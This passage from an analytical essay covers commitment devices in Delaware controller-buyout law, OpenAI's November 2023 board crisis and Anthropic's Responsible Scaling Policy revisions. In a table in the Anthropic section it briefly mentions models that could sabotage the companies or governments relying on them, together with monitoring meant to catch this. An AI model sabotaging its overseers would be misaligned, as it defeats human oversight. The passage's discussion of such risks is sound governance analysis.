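| Committee alone, fairness review | $120m | $48m | $20m | 100% | $52m |
| Committee and vote, fairness review | $80m | $32m | $20m | 90% | $25m |
| Committee and vote, lenient review | $80m | 0 | 0 | 90% | $72m |

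Under the old law, the controller in this example does best by using only a committee. Lenient court review makes it worthwhile for the controller to pay a higher price and risk the deal's defeat. Unlike the fines in the reputation model, this inducement rewards the controller for binding itself, and the controller cannot grant it to itself.

The minority in the example still gets $2 less than its shares are worth. The Supreme Court relied on the committee and the voters to secure a fair price, so it did not also ask judges to calculate one. Goshen, Hamdani and Lund (2025) argue that judges are badly placed to calculate a fair price when a deal involves an entrepreneur's own vision for a company, because nobody else can reliably value that vision. They see the rewards for procedure partly as a way for courts to avoid the task.

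### Why the promise must come before the bargaining

A controller that has not yet promised a minority vote can offer one in exchange for a lower price. Suppose the committee is holding out for $24 and the controller is offering $22. The controller can offer to let the minority vote if the committee accepts $22. The directors may well accept, since they can tell themselves that shareholders will make the final decision. But the shareholders can then choose only between $22 and no deal, and they have lost whatever the committee might have won by holding out. If the vote was certain from the beginning, the controller has to offer more money instead.

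Unlike some participants in the motorcycle experiment, the controller knows its side from the start, so the timing rule cannot make it impartial. The rule does remove something the controller could otherwise offer in exchange for a lower price.

Chief Justice Strine (2018), in *Flood v. Synutra International, Inc*, had to decide how late a controlling shareholder could promise the two protections. Liang Zhang and his associated entities controlled 63.5 per cent of Synutra. On 14 January 2016 he offered $5.91 a share for the rest without promising either protection. He promised both in a second letter on 30 January. The committee had not yet hired its lawyers or bankers, and it did not start negotiating over price until about seven months later. A shareholder argued that the second letter came too late, because the court had said in 2014 that the conditions must apply *ab initio*, "from the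 beginning".

Strine rejected this reading. He pointed out that a goal in the fifth minute of a football match comes at the beginning. The rule was meant to stop controllers from trading the protections for a lower price, and Zhang had made his promise before any bargaining in which he could have made that trade.

Justice Karen Valihura dissented. She would have required the controller to make the promise in its first formal written proposal, because the controller decides when to send that proposal and anyone can check what it contains. Events in the 16 days between Zhang's letters show why she was worried. Synutra's finance chief waived a conflict of interest so that the company's usual law firm could represent Zhang, and the board appointed a new independent director, whom Zhang had referred to the company on a friend's recommendation, and put him on the three-member committee. The majority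 found no sign that the waiver was connected to bargaining over the price. Under Valihura's rule, the court would not have had to examine that question, but a controller that corrected an honest omission the next morning would also have lost lenient review.

A year later, *Olenik v. Lodzinski* showed that economic bargaining can begin before anyone makes an offer. The private equity firm EnCap was on both sides of a merger between two oil and gas companies, Earthstone Energy and Bold Energy. According to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Supreme Court Revives Stockholder Claims*, Earthstone's management gave EnCap two valuations of Bold, first $305 million and then $335 million, before the formal offer, which included both protections. Earthstone's first and final offers both fell within that range, as Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Clarifies MFW's Ab Initio Requirement* notes.

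The companies had not yet bargained over terms, but the Supreme Court treated their joint valuation work as substantive economic negotiation because it had "fixed the field of play" for the eventual price (quoted in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *MFW Compliance in Controller-led transaction Olenik v. Lozinski*, 2019). The court reversed the dismissal and sent the case back. A controller that wants lenient review should therefore make its promises before exchanging valuations with the company. The same problem could arise for the company that promises to delay a product, if its managers have already agreed privately which test scores they would accept.

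*Synutra* also held that, when both protections are in place, a low price alone does not get shareholders past an early motion to dismiss. They must show that the committee was grossly negligent. A footnote in the 2014 opinion had implied that raising doubts about the price would be enough, but Strine called that passage confusing and declined to follow it. Zhang had raised his offer by only 2.4 per cent, to $6.05, but the committee had met 15 times with independent advisers. Strine reasoned that any closer review would have left controllers with no reason to accept the procedure.

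### Who counts as independent?

Perelman's opponents challenged three of the four directors who served on the M&F Worldwide committee. Delaware courts presume that a director is independent unless shareholders show that the director's ties to the controller are substantial enough to affect his or her judgment. Friendship, a shared social circle or past business is not enough by itself.

- Carl Webb had made a significant amount of money in business with Perelman, but the two had last dealt with each other nine years earlier.
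- Viet Dinh's law firm had earned $200,000 from MacAndrews & Forbes and a company in which it owned a large stake. Months after the merger, one of Perelman's executives invited Dinh to join the board of Revlon, another Perelman company.
- Martha Byorum had dealt with Perelman as a banker in the 1990s. Her later employer had received $100,000 for advising the same company that Dinh's firm had advised.

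The court accepted all three as independent. The shareholders had not compared any of these sums with the director's finances, so they could not show that the money mattered to the director. They also had no evidence that Dinh expected the Revlon invitation while he was on the committee. This test can identify a director who depends on the controller for income, but it is much less likely to identify one who hopes for a favour later, because there is seldom any record of such a hope. A fifth director, Bruce Slovin, withdrew from the committee the day after it was formed because of his current relationships, although he met the stock exchange's definition of independence.

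The Delaware Supreme Court's *In re Match Group, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2024) made the requirement stricter. The internet company IAC controlled 98.2 per cent of the votes in Match, which owned dating services, and wanted to separate the two businesses. It promised both protections from the start. One of the three members of Match's committee, Thomas McInerney, had been IAC's chief financial officer. He met IAC's chief executive several times during the talks and gave him the committee's counterproposal. The committee negotiated a planned dividend down from $2 billion to $850 million, most of which went to IAC, and won the minority another 2 per cent of the new company.

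The Court of Chancery had dismissed the shareholders' suit. It agreed that they had raised reasonable doubts about McInerney's independence, but a majority of the committee, two of its three members, was independent, and nobody had shown that he dominated the others. The Supreme Court reversed and required every member to be independent. This requirement is strict, but a bargaining committee needs to keep its lowest acceptable price secret, and a single member sympathetic to the controlling shareholder could reveal it.

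IAC's side had also suggested that one protection should be enough, because IAC was not buying out the minority. The Supreme Court disagreed and required both protections for lenient review of any deal in which a controller stood on both sides and received a benefit that other shareholders did not share. The case ended in 2025 with a $30 million cash payment to Match, according to *Court of Chancery Approves $30 Million Settlement* (2025) by Prickett Jones, the firm that represented the shareholders.

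### What happened to deals and prices

Controllers and their lawyers pay close attention to how a court will review a deal. Delaware courts once reviewed a buyout leniently if the controller bought shares directly from their holders, but strictly if it used a merger. *The Effect of Delaware Doctrine on Freezeout Structure & Outcomes* (Restrepo and Subramanian, 2015) cites evidence that deal planners responded to the difference.

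*Declining MOM Conditions in Freezeout Transactions and the MOOM Alternative* (Restrepo and Subramanian, 2026) reports that practitioners also responded to the M&F Worldwide ruling, largely using both a committee and a vote of the minority shareholders for most of the following decade. Three decisions in 2022 and 2023 then unintentionally gave them reasons to avoid the vote, and its use declined. The legal reward evidently induces controllers to use both procedures, but only while it is worth more to them than the risk of losing a vote.

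It is harder to tell whether the minority gets a better price. M&F Worldwide's minority shareholders received $25 a share, 47 per cent above the $16.96 closing price just before the offer. But the shares had traded at $20 to $24 the month before, and $25 was only about 4 per cent above the top of that range. Perelman's bankers had valued the shares at $10 to $32, so they could have defended almost any offer.

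The committees won small increases in the offers, of 4.2 per cent for M&F Worldwide and 2.4 per cent for Synutra. A controller that expects resistance may start with a higher offer, so a small increase is consistent with effective protection. But it may also start low to leave itself something to concede.

Neither committee had another buyer, which weakened its position. MacAndrews & Forbes had said it would not sell its own shares, and none of the 25 potential bidders that Synutra's bankers contacted was interested. The committees could refuse, but their shareholders would then have remained in a company with the same controller. Perelman's opponents also complained that many of the voters were arbitrageurs, who buy shares after an offer and profit from almost any deal that closes. The court replied that their motives did not make the vote any less free.

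The committee's power to refuse can also stop a deal that would have benefited everyone. Suppose the controller would pay up to $26 for shares worth $25, but the committee wrongly believes it can get $28. If the committee insists on $28, the deal fails. Counting completed deals does not reveal how often this happens, or how many controllers never made an offer because they disliked the procedure.

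### Senate Bill 21

A company can change the law that governs its internal affairs by reincorporating in another state, without moving its offices or staff. Tesla's shareholders voted to do this in 2024, and the company moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas. The vote came after a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package, finding that he controlled the deal and that its terms were unfair. The Delaware Supreme Court later reversed the judge's decision.

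Delaware stood to lose money if others followed, because it collects franchise taxes from the companies incorporated there. Potter Anderson, the law firm that later defended the state in court, describes concern about relocation and lost franchise taxes as part of the background to Senate Bill 21. Business groups and state officials supported the bill, which became law in March 2025, less than a year after *Match*.

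| | Supreme Court's rules after *Match* | Senate Bill 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Controller buys out the minority | Committee and minority vote | Committee and minority vote |
| Other deals that favour the controller | Committee and minority vote | Committee or minority vote |
| Deadline for promising the vote | Before economic bargaining | When the deal goes to shareholders |
| Minority support needed | Majority of the minority's shares | Majority of the votes the minority casts |
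| Committee turns out to have one conflicted member | No lenient review | Lenient review still possible if most of the impartial members approve |

For a deal like the Match separation, the controller can now use a committee and skip the vote, as Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) explains to clients. If the same choice were available in the invented buyout, the controller would get $120 million with only a committee and lenient review, compared with $72 million if it also held a vote, so few controllers would volunteer to hold one.

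The new voting threshold can also make a large difference. If holders of 24 million of the 40 million minority shares vote, approving a buyout takes slightly more than 12 million shares. Perelman's promise would have required more than 20 million.

The later deadline lets a controller withhold its promise of a vote during the bargaining, a tactic that *Synutra* and *Olenik* were meant to prevent. In a buyout, withholding the promise may no longer give the controller much leverage, because the committee knows that the controller needs the vote anyway to get lenient review. But a controller willing to risk a fairness trial can still credibly threaten to go ahead without a vote.

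If the board of a listed company has found that a director meets stock exchange standards for independence, the statute also strengthens the presumption that the director is independent. A shareholder with less than a third of the votes no longer counts as a controller unless it has a right to choose a majority of the board.

### Could the legislature do this?

Thomas Drew Rutledge, a shareholder in Clearway Energy, challenged the law soon after it passed. The Court of Chancery referred two questions to the Supreme Court. The first was whether the legislature had unconstitutionally taken away the Court of Chancery's power to do justice in such cases. Academics had raised this objection during the debate, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* (2026). The second concerned shareholders who already had claims when the law passed, because it also covered earlier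 deals unless somebody had sued over them by 17 February 2025.

On 27 February 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld SB 21. Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* reports that the court found the law neither stripped the Court of Chancery of its jurisdiction nor unconstitutionally eliminated existing claims. The court did not rule on whether the legislature was wise to relax the procedure.

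Defenders of the statute mainly argue that companies need to know in advance which procedure will protect a deal. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) presents the statute as a return to predictability after decisions such as *Match* widened fairness review. The argument has some merit, since IAC promised both protections at the start and still spent years in litigation because of one committee member. Holding a minority vote on every significant contract between a parent company and its subsidiary would also be slow and expensive.

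*Control and Its Discontents* (2025) goes further, arguing that controllers should not owe special duties to other shareholders when they act as shareholders, and that Delaware should rely on market forces and existing safeguards. Under its proposal, courts would apply moderate scrutiny where a controller had plausibly distorted the board's decision.

Neff, Gerber and colleagues recall in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments* that opponents called the statute unconstitutional and contrary to Delaware law. The stronger objection is that, for deals other than buyouts, the legislature removed one of the protections that had replaced judges' review of the price, without restoring that review. Judges had stopped examining prices because an independent committee and a minority vote, both certain from the start, were supposed to protect minority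 shareholders instead.

Controllers also had more power than minority shareholders to influence the rules. A controller with 60 per cent of the votes can usually approve a move to another state, while the minority can only sell its shares. The legislature had a stake in keeping companies whose controllers wanted easier rules, though it had none in any particular buyout. Delaware's courts could enforce the commitments a controller made, but they could not stop the legislature from reducing what controllers had to promise.

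Founders have some reason to want strict rules, because investors will pay more for shares that a controller cannot later take from them at a low price. That incentive is strongest before the founder sells shares to the public. Once investors have paid, a looser rule doesn't reduce what the founder received for those shares, and it lets the founder buy them back for less.

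## OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI wrote its strictest rules before it had much to sell. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. By AGI they meant systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, put it under the control of the nonprofit's board, and capped investors' returns, with a limit of 100 times their money for the first investors. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presents the cap as a way to avoid an incentive to pursue unlimited profit and release something catastrophically dangerous.

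OpenAI's board was an example of the kind of delegation Rogoff recommended for central banks. The directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission, and the independent directors held no shares in the company.

### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

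OpenAI did not say who would judge whether the condition had been met, so its own managers and board would have to decide. They would have to estimate a competitor's chances without seeing most of its research, decide whether it shared their values, and accept that it was ahead. Informed people can disagree about whether such a chance is 40 or 60 per cent, and managers who wanted to continue could sincerely choose the lower figure. OpenAI also left the details to case-by-case agreements, so even managers who accepted that the condition had been met could keep negotiating terms.

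The promise would also fall due when the company is close to AGI and has more to gain from carrying on than ever before. Concern for its reputation restrains a company least when it has the most to gain from breaking a promise.

It is unclear whether the promise still stands. Euronews (2026) reports that OpenAI left it out of the principles it published in April 2026. But the agreements that allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025 require the company to adopt the Charter, according to the advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026), which wants OpenAI to confirm that it remains committed. The board's power to dismiss the chief executive was much simpler, requiring only a majority of the directors, who used it in November 2023.

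### Five days

Much of the evidence about Sam Altman's dismissal as chief executive came out in 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders. Musk accused Altman and others of abandoning the nonprofit mission. On 18 May a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk said he would appeal. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* notes that the jury did not decide whether Altman had breached a duty to the mission. The witnesses testified under oath, but no court has decided whose account of Altman's dismissal was right.

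The board had six members, including Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On Thursday 16 November these four signed a document dismissing Altman, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. The next day they announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman as a director, and he resigned from the company.

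Testimony describes a slower process than the sudden coup by Sutskever that many outside theories proposed. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for roughly a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* (2025), he says the independent directors asked him for evidence and he sent them a 52-page memo. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, who publicly supported Altman's return a few days after the board fired him.

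On Saturday Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, had his lawyers draw up papers for a new company that could hire OpenAI's staff. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019. California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI* reports Nadella's testimony that employees were planning to quit en masse, so he offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone else who left. He did not want them to found a separate company or join other companies that were recruiting.

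On Sunday the directors stood by their decision and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. That night Murati and Altman exchanged dozens of text messages. She told him that the directors did not care if everyone quit, and that she hoped Nadella could "help undo this".

Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI employees, at first expressed "excitement" about a merger with OpenAI, according to Drew in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. The merger never happened. It would have looked a little like the assistance promised in the Charter, but the idea arose from a crisis at OpenAI, not from a forecast that Anthropic was about to build AGI.

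On Monday employees sent the board a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. News reports put the staff at about 770, and more than 750 of them signed within days. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed.

Many employees also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that reportedly valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and they were unlikely to pay that if the staff left. Sutskever testified that he had not worried about losing his own shares, and his lawyer told him not to say what they were worth.

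Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. The nonprofit board kept its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, but Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, three of the four directors who had used it, left the board. D'Angelo, the fourth, stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary.

### The directors' reasons

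Toner testified that there was no single cause for Altman's removal. She described a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Sutskever's memo accused Altman of lying and of setting his executives against one another. Murati testified that he told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman rejected this description of himself in his own testimony.

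If the directors were right about Altman, they had a strong case for firing him, because a part-time board depends on the chief executive for most of what it knows. McCauley said the directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what Altman told them, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. The board would also have been a poor safeguard against disaster if it had waited for proof of one before acting.

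The memo's evidence was weaker than its length suggests. Sutskever admitted that he had taken several claims from Murati without checking them. One concerned whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, had to go through a safety review. He had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion was in dispute, and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but he did not say that he had changed his mind about Altman.

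Sutskever also called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale, which the new board had hired, reached a similar view of the process. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but hurriedly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and that his conduct had not required his removal. The new directors owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, which is a reason for some caution about the review. Sutskever's criticism of the haste is harder to discount because he had voted for the dismissal.

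The directors also explained their decision badly. Nadella testified that he could not get a straight answer from them. They accused Altman of lacking candour but published no example, so employees had to decide whether to back a chief executive they knew without being able to assess the charge against him.

A director who holds no shares can still have a personal stake in a decision, and Toner could have lost her board seat. In October 2023 she published an article that, as Sutskever remembered it, criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever and Altman discussed asking her to leave the board, and Sutskever supported the idea at least once. This does not show that she voted to protect her seat, and three other directors voted the same way.

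### Could the mission require destroying the company?

During the crisis, the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that destroying the company would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that destroying it would be consistent with the mission.

A serious argument supports her answer. If directors may never risk the company, anyone who can credibly threaten to wreck it controls them. The nonprofit structure was supposed to let the board put the mission first, and a mission to benefit humanity might in some cases require closing a laboratory. Sutskever could imagine such a case, but he thought November 2023 was "definitely" not one.

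The case for giving in was that destroying OpenAI would not have ended its work. The same people would have carried on at Microsoft, under Altman, with no nonprofit above them. A director who cared only about the mission could therefore prefer Altman at OpenAI to Altman at Microsoft.

The board faced a problem of time inconsistency without any private interest, as the government does in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example. It may have been best for the board to announce in advance that it would dismiss a chief executive it could not trust, whatever the staff did. Once the staff were ready to leave, standing by the dismissal was no longer clearly best. OpenAI capped investors' returns and its independent directors held no shares, but neither arrangement helps against a threat to take the work elsewhere.

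### The right to decide and the knowledge to use it

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish the formal right to decide from effective control over decisions, which they call real authority. In their model, a principal holds the right to choose among projects, and an agent may know more about them. Let E be the probability that the principal learns which project is best for her, and e the probability that the agent learns which is best for him. If she is informed, she chooses. If only he is, she accepts his recommendation, because picking blindly could be disastrous. He therefore has effective control with probability

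(1 − E)·e.

Suppose the board learns enough to decide for itself 20 per cent of the time, and the chief executive knows enough 90 per cent of the time. His recommendation then settles 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of decisions, although the board could legally overrule every one. What this costs the board depends on how often the two want the same thing. If her best project is worth B to the principal, and the agent's favourite is also hers with probability α and otherwise worth nothing to her, she can expect

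E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

before counting the effort of finding out. When α is close to 1, a board can safely stay ignorant. Aghion and Tirole show that it may even gain by doing so, since an agent who expects his principal to interfere has less reason to look for good projects.

The years before the dismissal fit this account well. Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, which did not surprise her because she was used to the board being uninformed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). At the trial, Musk's lawyer played a clip from a 2024 podcast in which Altman seemed to acknowledge the former directors' complaint that he had kept de facto control of the board (California Insider, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*).

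The dismissal fits too, because Sutskever and Murati raised E by giving the directors information that did not pass through Altman. The directors overruled him within weeks. Sutskever understood how much this depended on secrecy. He kept the memo from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

But Aghion and Tirole's model cannot explain the reversal. The directors knew no less on Tuesday than they had on Friday, and the model assumes that people carry out an informed principal's decision. At OpenAI, almost the whole staff threatened to leave instead. The procedure failed at enforcement, one of the five points at which a procedure can fail.

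Control of information still mattered in one way, because the directors' best evidence had come from Murati and she did not tell the staff this. According to Toner, Murati did not want to be interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and did not realize that her own support would have done most to legitimize the decision.

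### Whom the staff expected one another to support

Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks why a popular president would obey a constitution that stands in his way. Levinson argues that pointing to the courts doesn't answer this, because it leaves unexplained why a president with an army listens to judges. OpenAI's directors were in the judges' position. Their legal right was undisputed, but the only people who could carry out their orders opposed them.

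In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast models a ruler who needs the support of at least one of two groups of citizens. If he seizes property from one group and both resist, he has to back down. If only one resists, it fails to stop him and is worse off for having tried. The group he has left alone will resist only if it expects the other group to resist too, and to help it in turn if he later targets it. A constitution helps by defining violations in advance, so that both groups respond to the same acts. Levinson uses similar reasoning to explain how constitutional rules last.

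OpenAI's directors needed the cooperation of the executives, the staff and Microsoft, and all three coordinated against them. A calculation with invented figures shows how this can happen even among employees who have no strong view of the chief executive. Suppose an employee values a job at a working OpenAI at 10, the same job after most of her colleagues have left at 0, and a job at an unrelated company at 3. If she thinks her colleagues will leave with probability p, staying is worth 10(1 − p), so she leaves only if p is above 0.7. If Microsoft then offers her a job alongside the same colleagues, which she values at 8, she leaves if p is above 0.2.

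Signing a letter that threatens to quit is easier than quitting. An employee who signs keeps the job she prefers if the board gives in, and each signature makes the next person more confident that the others will leave too. Nadella said he offered employees jobs at Microsoft because they were about to quit, but his offer also made it safer for them to threaten to leave.

If this account is right, we would expect some people to have signed even though they distrusted Altman or cared more about safety than about him. At least two did. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman only days before signing, testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

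Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, gave a similar reason. According to the site SarkariForms, she told the jury that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

The testimony of two witnesses is not enough to establish the motives of more than 750 people. Both were explaining an old decision, and Campbell testified for Musk's side. Hundreds of employees had posted messages supporting Altman over the weekend, before the letter, so many probably wanted him back regardless of what their colleagues did. The share sale also gave them a financial reason to want his return. Coordination probably better explains why nearly everyone signed than why most people did.

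The account also has a weakness, because it would have explained the staff rallying to the directors equally well. To predict anything, it needs a reason to expect one outcome over the other, and Levinson supplies one. In Louis Michael Seidman's summary in Jotwell, Levinson argues that an arrangement lasts when it strengthens groups that then defend it, as free speech created media companies with an interest in protecting it. OpenAI's structure instead strengthened groups with reasons to oppose it. The for-profit subsidiary produced employees with shares and an investor with billions of dollars at stake, while humanity, the board's beneficiary, could not organise to defend the board.

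Seidman objects that such forces work with or without a written constitution, so the text adds little. The events at OpenAI support him only in part. The written rule let four directors remove Altman, a famous chief executive, overnight, and he could not return until they agreed. This gave them bargaining power, though not enough to keep him out. In the settlement, Altman and Brockman gave up their board seats, at least for a time, and accepted an investigation.

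The directors might have done better if, before acting, they had secured Murati's public support, prepared Microsoft and written down their reasons. But each of these steps would have made Altman more likely to find out in advance. Keeping the plan secret from him meant also keeping it from the people whose help they would need to defend it.

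## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's directors could dismiss a chief executive, but no rule specified which dangers justified doing so. Anthropic tried to name the dangers beforehand in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023. It promised to stop building more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind what the models could do.

Anthropic modeled the policy on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It set out AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter precautions at each higher level, and Anthropic placed its models of the time at ASL-2. A model that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon, would need ASL-3 precautions. If Anthropic became able to build such a model before it could meet the ASL-3 requirements, it had to pause training or delay the release until it could.

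Anthropic ran the tests itself. Its board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before amending the policy, but did not need the Trust's consent. The board also had to publish any change before it took effect. A narrow escape clause let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic could do this only in consultation with governments, and had to make its case publicly as far as possible.

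### The first rewrite

Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024. The new version kept the promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, but tests specified in advance no longer settled whether a model had crossed a threshold. Instead, Anthropic's staff had to argue that the model was still far enough below the threshold. Anthropic made this change because fixed tests can miss new dangers or raise false alarms. But outsiders can check a score against a pass mark much more easily than they can check an argument.

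In the log of changes on its website, Anthropic (2026) also admits to four shortfalls during the policy's first year. It finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It replaced some placeholder tests with better ones, although on one reading it should have amended the policy first. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one area, the tests were not designed to give the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic thought all four posed minimal risk, and it deserves credit for reporting them, because outsiders would have struggled to discover them. It then extended the three-month interval to six to avoid rushed testing, although a three-day delay doesn't clearly justify three more months.

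The new escape clause mattered more. It allowed Anthropic to lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, on the grounds that Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. If Anthropic did so, it would have to acknowledge how high the total risk was and press the American government to regulate.

Anthropic could invoke this clause if it judged a single competitor to be careless, whereas the 2023 clause required an impending catastrophe. Suppose Anthropic has five competitors, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of having weaker safeguards when Anthropic must choose between pausing and falling behind. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent, so the clause would probably be available when Anthropic faced that choice.

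### A footnote in May 2025

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed what ASL-3 required. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3.

Part of the ASL-3 standard covered theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. The standard had explicitly excluded only one kind of insider from the thieves Anthropic had to guard against, "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic could now meet the standard without being able to stop a highly skilled employee acting alone, or an ordinary employee working for a foreign government.

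Anthropic called this a minor revision. It may have been an honest correction, since many researchers need access to the weights and few companies could reliably stop a skilled insider from stealing them. But it also closely resembled the earlier example of managers who lower the pass mark a week before the test. If the old footnote was a mistake, Anthropic could have corrected it when it revised the policy in October 2024 or March 2025, but it made the change only when the standard was about to apply.

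That month, Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need the stricter ASL-3 standard. It said it could no longer rule this out, and applied the standard as a precaution.

### What version 3.0 removed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause. In it, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every developer should do. The company wrote that it "cannot commit to following" its recommendations for the industry "unilaterally".

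| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps people with basic scientific training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that neither users nor thieves of the weights become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| A model helps expert teams to make new weapons far deadlier than past pandemics | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise governments on detection | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, which probably requires much stronger security |
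| A model could sabotage the company or government that relies on it | Describe its abilities, the monitoring and the risk in public reports | Make a strong argument that it will not |
| Models automate AI research | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and test how models behave | Make a strong argument that state-backed users, company insiders and the models themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

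Like the old promise, the right-hand column requires a developer to show that the danger is under control. The middle column lists activities, and Anthropic can complete some of them without the danger being under control. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets and not hard commitments.

Version 3.0 still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It must then delay until it has contained the risk as well as they have.

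Neither duty applies when several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. The original promise would have hurt Anthropic most in that situation. OpenAI's Charter had the same problem, because a company can rarely be sure what its competitors are about to build.

### Risk Reports and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic replaced the promise with a commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, the company must explain how dangerous its models are, what it has done about the danger, and why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Trust.

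The board and the Trust must both approve the report when a "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision, meaning that Anthropic defends a dangerous model partly by arguing that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. The rule puts an outside check on the argument that a company with a stake in the outcome would find most convenient. But the two officers oversee the report, so they can largely determine which argument it rests on. If they conclude that the risk is low in absolute terms, they don't need anyone's approval.

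The Trust is Anthropic's main attempt at delegation. Its members have no financial stake in the company, and under the arrangement Anthropic announced in 2023, they would eventually appoint a majority of the board. Directors who ignored them might not be reappointed, so they have more influence over the RSP than a right to be consulted would give them on its own. Anthropic also said in 2023 that sufficiently large majorities of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without its members' agreement. McCallum's objection to independent central banks therefore applies in a weaker form, since shareholders who want a launch can change the Trust's powers but would have to organise a large majority first.

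Version 3.2, of April 2026, strengthened the Trust. It can now request an outside review of any Risk Report, approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer and expect regular briefings. The briefings matter because overseers may otherwise learn too little from the chief executive, as the former OpenAI directors did. But the Trust still has no veto over amendments, so the board could remove these powers through the same procedure that granted them.

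### Would a lone pause make things worse?

Anthropic's first argument for version 3.0 is that pausing alone could increase total risk. If one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the company that stopped loses the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

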